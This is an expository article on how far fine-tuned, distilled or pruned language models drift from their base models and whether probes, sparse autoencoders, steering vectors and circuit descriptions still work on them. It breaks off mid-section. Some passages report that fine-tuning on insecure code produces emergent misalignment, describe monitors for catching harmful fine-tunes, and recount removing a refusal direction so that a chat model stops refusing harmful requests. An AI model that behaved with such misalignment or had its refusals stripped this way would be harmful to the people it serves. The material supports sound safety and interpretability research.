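# Measuring how far a fine-tuned model has moved from its foundation model

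## Foundation models, derivatives and the tools used to understand them

A foundation model is a large neural network that a laboratory trains once, at great cost, on a broad collection of text or images, and that other people then adapt to their own purposes. Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma are families of such models whose developers publish the trained network for anyone to download. Someone who downloads one can train it further on medical questions, teach it to reason at length, or cut it down to run on a phone. The result is a derivative, and the model it came from is its base model. (Many writers reserve "base model" for a network that has had no training as a chat assistant. For comparing models a looser sense is more useful: the base is whatever the derivative started from, chat model or not.)

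Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what goes on inside neural networks, have studied a small number of base models closely. Whether their findings hold for a given derivative depends on what the adaptation changed. Researchers can quantify that change in several ways, which measure quite different things.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate numbers the calculation produces, and they vary with the input.

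Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

Take a model far too small to be useful, whose residual stream holds two numbers. A token reaches some layer as the vector (1, 2), and the layer has four weights:

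$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying gives (1, −1). The layer adds this to its input, so the stream leaves as (2, 1), which is the activation at this layer and token. If further training changes the 0.5 to 0.6, the same token leaves the layer as (2.2, 1), but a token that arrives as (1, 0) leaves as it did before. A small change in the weights can therefore change some activations and not others, and predicting which ones requires knowing the model's inputs as well as its weights.

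Real layers also contain attention blocks, which carry information between tokens, and other blocks that are not simple multiplications. They are much wider, too. Gemma 3 1B, the small model used in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), has 26 layers and a residual stream of 1,152 numbers per token. Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token.

### Making a derivative

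Fine-tuning resumes training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. In full fine-tuning every weight is free to move. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product acts as a correction:

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

Here $r$ is the rank, the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. In the toy model, the column (1, 0) times the row (0, 0.1) produces the change from 0.5 to 0.6, so a LoRA of rank 1 could have made it. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has almost 17 million weights, and a LoRA of rank 8 trains about 65,000 numbers in their place. The distinction between full fine-tuning and LoRA mostly doesn't matter to someone comparing the models afterwards. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtract the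 base weights from the derivative's for full fine-tuning, multiply out the two thin matrices for LoRA, and treat the two results as the same kind of object.

The choice of training signal probably matters more. In supervised fine-tuning the developer supplies the answers and training makes them more likely. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a reward scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the two objectives side by side:

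$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right] \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[A(x,y)\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

The term $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $A$ is the answer's reward relative to other answers to the same prompt. Reinforcement learning only reweights answers the model already had some probability of giving, so it should change the model less than supervised fine-tuning does, and this seems to be the case. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) compared activations using the cosine of the angle between them, where 1 means the same direction. The cosine was 0.9998 or higher for reinforcement-learning checkpoints and between 0.79 and 0.96 for distilled models, which DeepSeek had made by supervised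 fine-tuning on 800,000 samples produced with its reasoning model R1.

Continued training, or continued pretraining, trains the model on more raw text, perhaps in a new language. Pruning deletes weights to make the model smaller or faster, often with a short round of retraining to repair the damage. Pruning can also narrow the residual stream, in which case a tool built to read 4,096 numbers won't work on the pruned model. Developers also apply these methods one after another. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the Hugging Face model-sharing site, attributes 7% of model downloads to models that have gone through at least two rounds of derivation.

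### What understanding a base model consists of

Nobody can fully explain how any large model works. Researchers have a set of tools that they built on a particular model, and each tool reads or changes something specific.

The simplest tool is the linear probe, a classifier that takes an activation $h$, computes $w \cdot h + b$, and outputs "yes" when the result is positive. Researchers train probes to detect, for example, whether a statement is true or a request is harmful, and a few hundred labelled examples are enough. In the toy model, let $w$ be (1, −1) and $b$ be −0.5. The original activation (2, 1) scores 0.5 and the fine-tuned one (2.2, 1) scores 0.7, so the output is "yes" for both. If fine-tuning had moved the activation to (2, 1.6) instead, the score would have been −0.1 and the output would have changed. A probe responds only to movement along $w$, as Tsatsos points out, so moving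 the activation much farther, to (12, 11), would have left the score at 0.5.

A steering direction is a vector that researchers add to a model's residual stream to push its behaviour one way. They usually find it by contrasting two sets of activations. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses five system prompts that embody a trait such as honesty and five that contradict it, each paired with 30 questions. The direction is the difference between the two groups' mean activations, rescaled to length one.

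A circuit description is an account of which components carry out a task and how they pass information along. One example is the work of Prakash and colleagues, cited by Tsatsos, on how a model tracks which entity has which attribute.

Sparse autoencoders need a longer explanation. A single coordinate of the residual stream seldom means anything by itself, because models appear to store many more concepts than they have coordinates, with each concept as a direction in the space. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that tries to recover those directions. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, gives the standard form. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, and the decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation of $h$:

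$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network is trained to reconstruct each activation accurately while keeping nearly all of $f$ at zero, so it represents each activation with a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a latent, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds when it is active. Researchers look at the texts on which a latent is active and try to name it. The column can also serve as a steering direction.

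Suppose the toy model's dictionary has a latent with direction (0.8, 0.6), and that its encoder computes the overlap with that direction and subtracts 0.2. For the activation (2, 1) the overlap is 2.2, so the latent takes the value 2. If all other latents are at zero, the decoder returns (1.6, 1.2). The reconstruction error is what is left over, (0.4, −0.2), and its squared length is 4% of the squared length of the activation. For the fine-tuned activation (2.2, 1) the same calculation gives a little over 5%. The dictionary fits slightly worse, because nobody trained it on this model. Over many tokens the corresponding figure is the unexplained variance,

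$$\frac{\sum \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Zero is a perfect reconstruction. At 1 the dictionary does no better than guessing the average every time, and the value can go higher still.

Some researchers keep a base model's dictionary fixed and use it to observe what training does. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* does this with published SAEs for Gemma, on the grounds that any change in a frozen dictionary's latents must come from the model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses the same approach to follow a model through reinforcement learning. The reasoning is sound, but the dictionary may lack an entry for a concept the model learns in training. That concept will then show up partly in the reconstruction error and partly as odd activity in latents whose names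 no longer fit.

### One studied model, many derivatives

Hugging Face holds over three million public models, and developers have built more than 170,000 derivatives on Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the site's autumn report. Alibaba's figure, which Fortune (2026) reported in August, is above 300,000. An earlier Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, put growth at roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. At 200 a day, a check that took one hour per model would keep eight machines running around the clock for the Qwen family alone. Training a new SAE for each derivative and interpreting its latents is not feasible at that rate.

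These counts overstate the problem somewhat. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the family tree of one IBM language model and found 146 derivatives over five generations. Of its eighteen direct descendants, thirteen were quantizations (copies with the weights rounded to save memory) and five were fine-tunes. There is also some reason to hope that tools built for a base model will work on its fine-tunes. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, note that fine-tuning typically uses far less computing power than the original training, and expect its effects to be correspondingly limited. That expectation is about the typical case, but someone who relies on a probe to catch harmful requests needs to know whether the effects are limited in their particular model.

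### Three things a distance might predict

Measuring how far a derivative has moved is useful only if the distance predicts something, and there are at least three things one might want it to predict.

A tool built for a foundation model can stop working after further training, sometimes severely and sometimes gradually. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that unexplained variance under the original dictionary rose above 1 when researchers fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), a small language model's dictionaries fit the model steadily less well as it trained on its own text over successive generations.

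A derivative may also have lost abilities the base model had, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Gains on the new task came with substantial losses on those benchmarks under supervised fine-tuning, while reinforcement learning hardly changed the benchmark scores.

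Lastly, fine-tuning can introduce harmful behaviour. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code also recommended dangerous actions in conversations unrelated to code. They named this emergent misalignment.

A derivative's internal directions, abilities and behavior can change separately. Its internal directions might shift while it keeps every ability, so that the base model's tools stop working on it but nothing else is wrong. It might lose its ability in French while a probe for harmful requests still works. Base-model tools may also still work fully on a derivative that has become harmful. Nghiem and colleagues depend on this, since their monitor for emergent misalignment measures the fine-tuned model along trait directions taken from the model before fine-tuning.

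A distance, meanwhile, squeezes a change in thousands of dimensions into one number, and each of the three outcomes depends on a different part of that change. Tsatsos measured how far successor models had rotated the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts. The rotation was 17° to 35°, which sounds alarming, and the probes' accuracy on the main test set barely moved. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of the weight change did not consistently track forgetting, whereas the shift in output probabilities did. (How tightly is less clear. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) looked for the same relationship and found a correlation of only 0.52.)

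The contrast between the size and direction of a weight change is even sharper for harmful behaviour. Bao and colleagues scored measures by AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a random harmful derivative above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The size of the weight change scored between 0.64 and 0.74, depending on the setting. A score that compared the direction of the change with those of fine-tunes of known character reached 0.91 to 1.00. The distance that activations move is also a weak guide to harm. Nghiem and colleagues found that two fine-tunes of Llama had drifted almost equally far along the main axis of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%.

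### Cheap measures and the direct test

The measures that take little compute fall into four families. Weight measures subtract one model's weights from the other's and compute the size or direction of the difference. Activation measures run both models on the same inputs and compare their internal vectors. A common one is CKA, which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly the two models arrange those inputs. Output measures compare the probabilities the models assign to possible next tokens, usually with KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. Feature measures estimate what share of learned concepts the two models have in common, often with a crosscoder, an SAE trained on both models at once.

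These measures are needed because direct tests are not always practical. Running a probe on a derivative and counting its mistakes shows whether it works there, but this takes labelled examples and must be repeated for every tool. Forgetting is harder to test directly, because no set of benchmarks covers everything a foundation model could do before fine-tuning. KL divergence appeals to Shenfeld and colleagues partly because they can measure it on the new task, without data from the old ones. Tests for harmful behaviour reveal only what their questions elicit, and they are slow. Nghiem and colleagues had each model write answers and GPT-4o grade them, whereas their monitor reads one activation for each of 115 neutral prompts and generates no text. Weight measures can be computed without running the model.

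Nghiem and colleagues propose their monitor as a canary, a measurement that takes little compute and is used to decide when to run the full evaluation. That seems the right goal for all four families. But someone first has to run the full evaluation on a fair number of derivatives to learn which readings should cause alarm.

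## Testing base-model tools directly on a derivative

To test a base-model tool directly, researchers run it unchanged on the derivative and measure how much worse it does. A feature dictionary, unlike a probe, has no correct answers to be scored against, so they measure how well it reconstructs the derivative's activations and how much the derivative's predictions worsen when the reconstructions replace the original activations.

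### The procedure for a dictionary

Suppose someone wants to use a base model's layer 16 SAE on a fine-tune. They can test whether it still works as follows.

1. Choose some text, run the derivative on it, and save the layer-16 activation $h$ at every token.
2. Pass each $h$ through the unchanged encoder and decoder to get the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Record the unexplained variance and the average number of latents active per token.
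3. Run the derivative again, this time overwriting $h$ with $\hat{h}$ at layer 16 and letting the later layers carry on from there. Researchers call this splicing. Record the loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ over all tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.
4. Do the same with the base dictionary on the base model, and with a dictionary trained on the derivative.

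Running the dictionary on its own base model provides a baseline for its performance on the derivative. The purpose of reusing it is to avoid training new dictionaries on the derivative, but at least a few are needed to find out how well any dictionary could perform there.

Researchers usually convert the spliced loss into a score:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{splice}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

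$L_{\text{clean}}$ is the model's ordinary loss, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. A score of 100% means splicing did not raise the loss.

The number of active latents per token is a useful warning sign for some dictionaries, because a dictionary that fits badly often activates many more of them. The count is useless for a TopK dictionary, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on every token, so the count never changes.

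### Mistral, Qwen and the first Gemma

Kissane and colleagues, whose results Tsatsos summarises, ran this test in 2024 on three pairs of base and chat models. They trained one dictionary on each model, at a middle layer, and tried each dictionary on both members of the pair. These are the results on the chat models, using ordinary web and book text:

| Chat model | Dictionary trained on | Active latents | Unexplained variance | Ordinary loss | Spliced loss |
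|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | base | 126 | 0.39 | 1.70 | 1.80 |
| Mistral-7B | chat | 101 | 0.31 | 1.70 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | base | 18 | 0.41 | 2.99 | 3.23 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | chat | 27 | 0.24 | 2.99 | 3.42 |
| Gemma v1 2B | base | 219 | 16 | 3.13 | 10.12 |
| Gemma v1 2B | chat | 60 | 0.21 | 3.13 | 3.19 |

On Mistral, the base and chat dictionaries recovered similar shares of the loss (98.85% and 99.01%), but the base dictionary explained 60.9% of the variance and the chat dictionary 69.2%. Part of the discrepancy comes from the loss score's zero point, which is the model's loss when a middle layer is zeroed. That loss is 10.37, which makes the score's denominator 8.67, so almost any reconstruction scores in the high nineties. On Mistral's own answers to instructions, splicing in the base dictionary tripled the loss from 0.16 to 0.49, and the score was still 97.4%. The added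 loss is a better measure, and on the web and book text it was 0.10 for the base dictionary and 0.08 for the chat dictionary.

The other part is that much of the variance in an activation has little to do with the next token. In the Qwen rows, an extreme case, the base dictionary left far more variance unexplained than the chat dictionary, yet did less damage when spliced in. The spliced loss is the relevant measure for editing activations without breaking the model, but the unexplained variance matters when using the dictionary to read a rare concept, since the concept could be in the variance the dictionary misses.

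Transfer failed on Gemma v1 2B. The base dictionary had an unexplained variance of 16, which made it worse than useless, and splicing in its reconstructions hurt the model nearly as much as zeroing the layer. Kissane and colleagues found that the chat model's weights had moved unusually far from the base model's and took this to be the cause. Their explanation is plausible but rests on one failure among three model pairs.

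All of these figures leave out a small number of very large activations, under 1% of the total, which occur mostly at the marker that opens a text and at newlines. Base dictionaries reconstruct them badly on chat models. On Mistral they make up about two tokens in a thousand, but including them cuts the variance explained from 60.9% to 32.2%, because the measure squares each error. The spliced loss rises only from 1.80 to 1.84. On Qwen, including them pushes the variance explained below zero. Brief further training on the chat model's activations repairs the dictionary, but anyone running the test should still report figures with and without these tokens, so that readers can tell whether a low score comes from a broken dictionary or a few extreme tokens.

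### Change of text and change of model

People use a chat model on different text from its base model, so a dictionary can do worse on the chat model even if fine-tuning isn't the cause. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the text from the effect of fine-tuning. They took two models each from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and trained TopK dictionaries of 65,536 latents at roughly 35%, 55% and 75% of each model's depth. They then measured unexplained variance for the base model on web text, the base model on chat conversations, and the chat model on chat conversations.

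Moving from web text to conversations raised unexplained variance by about 5%, and swapping the base model for the chat model added another 2 to 3%. Most of the total increase of 7 to 8% therefore came from the change in text. Qwen2.5 showed hardly any increase, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in its original training data.

Dictionaries trained directly on the chat models beat those transferred from the base models by about 9%. The true gap may be somewhat larger, since the chat dictionaries had a quarter as much training data as the base ones.

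The procedure should test the base model on the derivative's kind of text as well as on its own. This takes no training, and it prevents someone from attributing poor results to medical fine-tuning when the cause is that the dictionary handles medical writing poorly.

The depth of the layer also matters. Kissane and colleagues tested only middle layers, and Galichin and colleagues went no deeper than three quarters of the way through the model. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested six layers, including the last, of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked tokens over many passes instead of writing from left to right. At the first five of these layers, a base dictionary and one trained on the instruction-tuned model did about equally well. At the last layer, splicing in the base dictionary did much more harm than splicing in the other, especially on the model's own answers. I would not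 be surprised to see the same in ordinary language models, because the last layer is closest to the choice of token, which is what instruction tuning trains. However, a single diffusion model is weak evidence.

### The same latents in different places

A dictionary might transfer simply because fine-tuning hardly moved the activations. Galichin and colleagues checked this by running each base model and its chat version on the same 10 million tokens of web text. They kept only the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine below 0.9, which were 13% to 17% of the total depending on depth. On those tokens they computed an explained ratio and an intersection ratio:

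$$\text{ER} = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{chat}} - \hat{h}_{\text{chat}} \rVert^2}{\lVert h_{\text{chat}} - h_{\text{base}} \rVert^2} \qquad \text{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|}$$

The squared distances are averages over tokens, and $F$ is the set of latents active on a token.

The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7. A ratio below 1 means the base dictionary's reconstruction is closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's own activation is, so the dictionary captures something specific to the chat model. The intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each dictionary keeps exactly 100 latents per token, so if the two models share $s$ of them, the ratio is $s/(200-s)$. Ratios of 0.1 and 0.5 therefore correspond to about 18 and 67 shared latents out of 100.

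Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift. On their account, fine-tuning mostly keeps the concepts in the dictionary and changes when the model uses them. The overlap figures exaggerate the change for a typical token, because they cover only the tokens on which the models diverged most. The figures also need to be compared with a noise floor, because a TopK dictionary that keeps 100 latents drops the 101st even if it was almost as active as the 100th. Even a small, meaningless change to an activation will therefore replace some latents with others.

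Their case study of refusal is more persuasive. Earlier work had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, and that removing this direction stops the refusals. Galichin and colleagues computed the direction for Gemma-2-2B's chat model. They then used the base dictionary to list the 64 latents whose activity rose most on harmful instructions compared with harmless ones, making one list from the chat model's activations and another from the base model's. Only 5 latents were on both lists.

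They tried to rebuild the refusal direction from each list. The chat model's 64 latents gave a direction with a cosine of 0.51 to the true one, and removing it from the chat model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%. With the base model's 64 latents, the cosine was 0.34 and the share fell only to about 70%. Both lists came from the same dictionary, which was trained on a model that had never learned to refuse as a chat assistant does. The more useful latents were already in that dictionary, but finding them required the chat model's activations.

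Some of the difference between the lists may come from formatting, although 5 out of 64 is still very low. The chat model received each instruction inside its chat template, while the base model received it as plain text followed by a line break, so the weights are not the only source of difference between the two sets of activations.

A dictionary trained on the base model can reconstruct a derivative's activations well even if its latents no longer fire on the same kinds of text. Suppose a researcher named a latent "instructions for making weapons" after reading the texts that activated it in the base model. In the derivative, the latent's direction may still be useful in many reconstructions, but the latent may respond to something broader or fail to fire on the relevant requests. Low unexplained variance does not rule this out. To check, the researcher has to collect the activating texts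 again from the derivative and read them, which takes some computing time but no training.

### Pruned models

Pruning removes weights from a model without training it further, so it shouldn't add new behaviour that an old dictionary fails to cover. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) tests Gemma Scope, the dictionaries Google published for its Gemma models, on pruned copies of two of those models. It compares two ways of choosing which weights to delete. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input and deletes the weights with the smallest products, so a small weight can survive if its input is large.

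The table also includes their perplexity measurements. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so a model that splits its probability evenly among 64 tokens has a perplexity of 64.

| Model | Pruning method | Weights deleted | Unexplained variance | Active latents | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | none | 0% | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B | magnitude | 20% | 0.015 | 10.2 | 94 |
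| Gemma 3 1B | magnitude | 30% | 0.024 | 10.0 | 333 |
| Gemma 3 1B | magnitude | 50% | 0.077 | 4.5 | over 1,000,000 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda | 30% | 0.016 | 10.4 | 822 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda | 50% | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 0% | 0.267 | 89.4 | 410 |
| Gemma 2 2B | magnitude | 30% | 0.369 | 52.9 | 2,359 |
| Gemma 2 2B | magnitude | 50% | 0.533 | 57.9 | 303,290 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda | 30% | 0.283 | 93.1 | 489 |
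| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda | 50% | 0.373 | 111.9 | 904 |

The dictionaries fit Wanda-pruned models better than magnitude-pruned ones at every matched pruning level. Borobia and colleagues conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep using existing dictionaries until about 50% of the weights are removed. That is fair as a claim about reconstruction, but a dictionary can fit a model well even when the model no longer works. The Gemma 3 model with half its weights removed has a perplexity of 34,020, so it can barely predict text, yet the dictionary leaves only 2.4% of the variance unexplained. At 30%, Wanda preserved the dictionary's fit better than magnitude pruning did but damaged the model's predictions more.

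The very low unexplained variance for Gemma 3 may be partly an artefact. The published dictionary left 0.011 of the variance unexplained with about 11 latents per token. Borobia and colleagues trained their own dictionaries on the unpruned model after rescaling every activation coordinate to the same spread, and these left 0.367 unexplained with 64 latents per token. A few coordinates with huge values probably account for most of the variance in the raw activations, so a dictionary that reconstructs those accurately scores well even if it reconstructs the rest poorly.

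Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, added the comparison with a retrained dictionary. They pruned half the weights of Gemma-2-2B with Wanda and tested the original dictionary against one trained on the pruned model. In the residual stream, the original explained slightly less variance (0.867 against 0.883). But replacing the pruned model's activations with the original dictionary's reconstructions gave a loss of 3.234, against 3.297 with the retrained dictionary and 3.125 with no dictionary. They also tested whether editing the dictionary's latents could change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. The original did better on all three attributes of Nobel prize winners and worse on all three attributes of cities, so the results overall gave little reason to retrain.

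These two studies used the same model, pruning method, amount of pruning and layer, but got unexplained variances of 0.373 and 0.133. Choices such as the size of the dictionary and the test text can easily produce a gap like that. An unexplained variance therefore means little unless it is compared with the same dictionary's result on the unpruned model. Many developers retrain a model after pruning it, but neither study did.

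### Probes

Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two derivatives of each, a distilled reasoning model and the developer's chat model. The main test set uses alarming words in both harmful and harmless requests, such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?". The probes scored AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on their own base models, and their scores on the derivatives differed from these by −0.011 to +0.027. Probes trained on the derivatives themselves beat the transferred ones in all eight cases, but only by 0.006 to 0.033.

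AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks prompts, but blocking requests also requires a cutoff, and the cutoff transferred much less well. Tsatsos applied the default cutoff of zero to a separate set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of them on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models, although AUROC on this second test set changed by no more than 0.042. Distillation seems to have raised the scores of many prompts together, which puts more harmless prompts above the cutoff without changing the ranking much. A new cutoff might fix much of this, but checking AUROC alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

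Something similar happens during continued training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes to predict benchmark performance from one checkpoint of OLMo3-7B, then applied them to later checkpoints and to copies damaged with random noise. A probe from step 200,000 had an AUROC of 0.764 on its own checkpoint, 0.763 at step 800,000 and 0.751 on the most damaged copy. But that damage cut the model's actual score from 0.50 to 0.29, while the predicted score fell only from 0.52 to 0.46.

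A probe can also transfer because it has learned to pick up words in the prompt that give the answer away, and such a probe will work on any model that represents those words in roughly the same way. To check for this, Tsatsos trained a classifier on the text alone. It scored 0.73 on the main test set, well below the probes. On the second set it scored 0.64 and the Llama probe scored only 0.67, so that probe's successful transfer there is weak evidence that Llama's representation of harm survived.

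Transfer also varies by subject. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) covers probes for facts that a chat model declines to state. Probes trained on the base model often did as well as probes trained on the chat model, particularly for facts about countries. They did markedly worse in some cases, especially for political figures and invented names, but in many of the cases where they did poorly, the probes trained on the chat model did too.

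Like dictionaries, probes can degrade more when the text changes than when the model does. In *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026), which concerns models that call external software tools, a probe trained on one fine-tuning checkpoint scored 0.986 on that checkpoint and 0.982 on the next. On a different dataset, the AUROC for Qwen3-8B fell to 0.770.

The size of a probe's scores is harder to compare than its accuracy. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers a neat design for this. The researchers fine-tuned a model into 30 personas and used probes for whether the model represents a statement as true. They scored 14,400 statements in all four combinations of original or fine-tuned model and original or refitted probe:

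| | Original probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.891 | −1.317 |
| Fine-tuned model | −1.242 | −1.606 |

When each model is run with its own probe, the average falls by 0.715. Averaged over the rows and columns, changing the model accounts for 0.320 of the fall and changing the probe for 0.395, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole fall to fine-tuning. All 30 refitted probes were about 96% accurate on their training data, so accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

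### Steering directions

A steering direction computed from a base model's activations can steer a derivative but have no effect on the base model. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, the tendency of reasoning models to write "Wait" and try another approach. They ran the base model Llama-3.1-8B over text written by the reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it by distillation. To get the direction, they took the base model's average activation shortly before each backtrack and subtracted its average over the whole text.

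Adding this direction to the reasoning model increased backtracking about as much as adding a direction computed from the reasoning model's own activations. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Neither made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues infer that the base model already represented something relevant, and that training on reasoning connected it to a new behaviour.

This is another form of feature drift, in which the derivative responds differently to the same direction. Testing a steering direction on the base model can therefore miss what it will do to a derivative. The direction was also a poor probe, because it was active across much of the text and its activity didn't match backtracking well. A direction that steers a behaviour may not be good at detecting it. The evidence covers only one behaviour in one reasoning model, though, and random noise also made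 that model write "Wait" somewhat more often.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) measured transfer across more models. They used reinforcement learning to train a steering vector for every layer to improve performance on mathematics problems, then inserted the vectors into related models. On their scale, 0 is no gain and 1 is the gain a model gets from its own vectors. Vectors trained on a base model scored 0.94 on the corresponding chat model for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.55 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.74 for Llama-3.1-8B. They scored only 0.36 and 0.32 on Qwen's specialised mathematics models.

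Alibaba made the mathematics models by continued training on a large body of mathematical text, which probably changes a model more than instruction tuning does. The vectors may also have helped these models less because they were already trained on mathematics, although the scoring partly corrects for this by comparing each model with its own vectors. In one combination, vectors from the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model made the chat model of the same size worse, with a score of −0.34.

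### Circuits

For circuits, researchers can test whether a repeated search on the derivative ranks the same components highest, and whether the base model's circuit still performs its task there. Studies that only compare lists of components get very different results. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports that base and chat models shared between 8.5% and 29% of their top 200 neurons on three tasks, although the neurons stayed concentrated in the same late layers. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) compares the 300 most important connections before and after fine-tuning to reduce us-versus-them bias. GPT-2 Small kept 98% of them in each of three circuits, even though the training had reduced the bias. Llama-3 kept 84% in one circuit and none in another.

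Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, ran both tests. Anchoring is the tendency of an irrelevant number in a question to pull the answer towards it. They ranked the connections in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and their chat versions by how much each one contributed to this effect, and took the top 5% as the circuit. To test a circuit, they ran the model on a question without the irrelevant number, kept the circuit's activations, and replaced all the others with activations from the version that included it. Faithfulness is the share of the difference between the two versions that the circuit preserves:

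$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for the correct answer over the anchor, $N$ is the whole network, and $\emptyset$ is an empty circuit.

Base and chat models shared 64% to 66% of their top connections, but for low anchors their circuits transferred poorly. The Llama chat model's own circuit had a faithfulness of 0.408, while the base model's circuit had 0.166 when tested in the chat model. The drop was larger in the opposite direction, where Qwen's base model scored 0.917 with its own circuit and 0.291 with the chat model's. Transfer was often much better for high anchors and for circuits that kept more of the network.

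As a control, Owusu and colleagues compared the circuits for low and high anchors within a single model. These circuits shared 66% to 71% of their connections and transferred to each other almost perfectly. The base and chat models' circuits overlapped nearly as much but failed in each other's place. A researcher therefore can't tell from this much overlap whether a circuit description will hold in a derivative, and has to run the intervention there.

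## Measuring the change in weights

Subtracting one model's weights from the other's takes the least compute of any comparison. Kissane and colleagues attributed a base dictionary's failure on Gemma v1 to the size of this difference. But the difference consists of millions or billions of numbers, and the usual ways of reducing them to one number can give very different impressions of the same fine-tune.

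### Norms, rank and Fisher weighting

Let $W_0$ be a weight matrix in the base model, $W_1$ the same matrix in the derivative, and $\Delta W = W_1 - W_0$. The Frobenius norm is the ordinary length of the difference, treated as one long list of numbers:

$$\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \Delta W_{ij}^2}$$

The Frobenius norm of the change measures the total amount of movement. For a whole model, the sum of squares runs over every matrix. Dividing by $\lVert W_0 \rVert_F$ gives the relative norm, which makes models of different sizes roughly comparable. When further training changed one weight of the toy model from 0.5 to 0.6, the norm of the change was 0.1. The norm of $W_0$ is 1.12, so the relative norm is 8.9%.

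The spectral norm is the most that the change can do to any single input of length one:

$$\lVert \Delta W \rVert_2 = \max_{\lVert x \rVert = 1} \lVert \Delta W x \rVert$$

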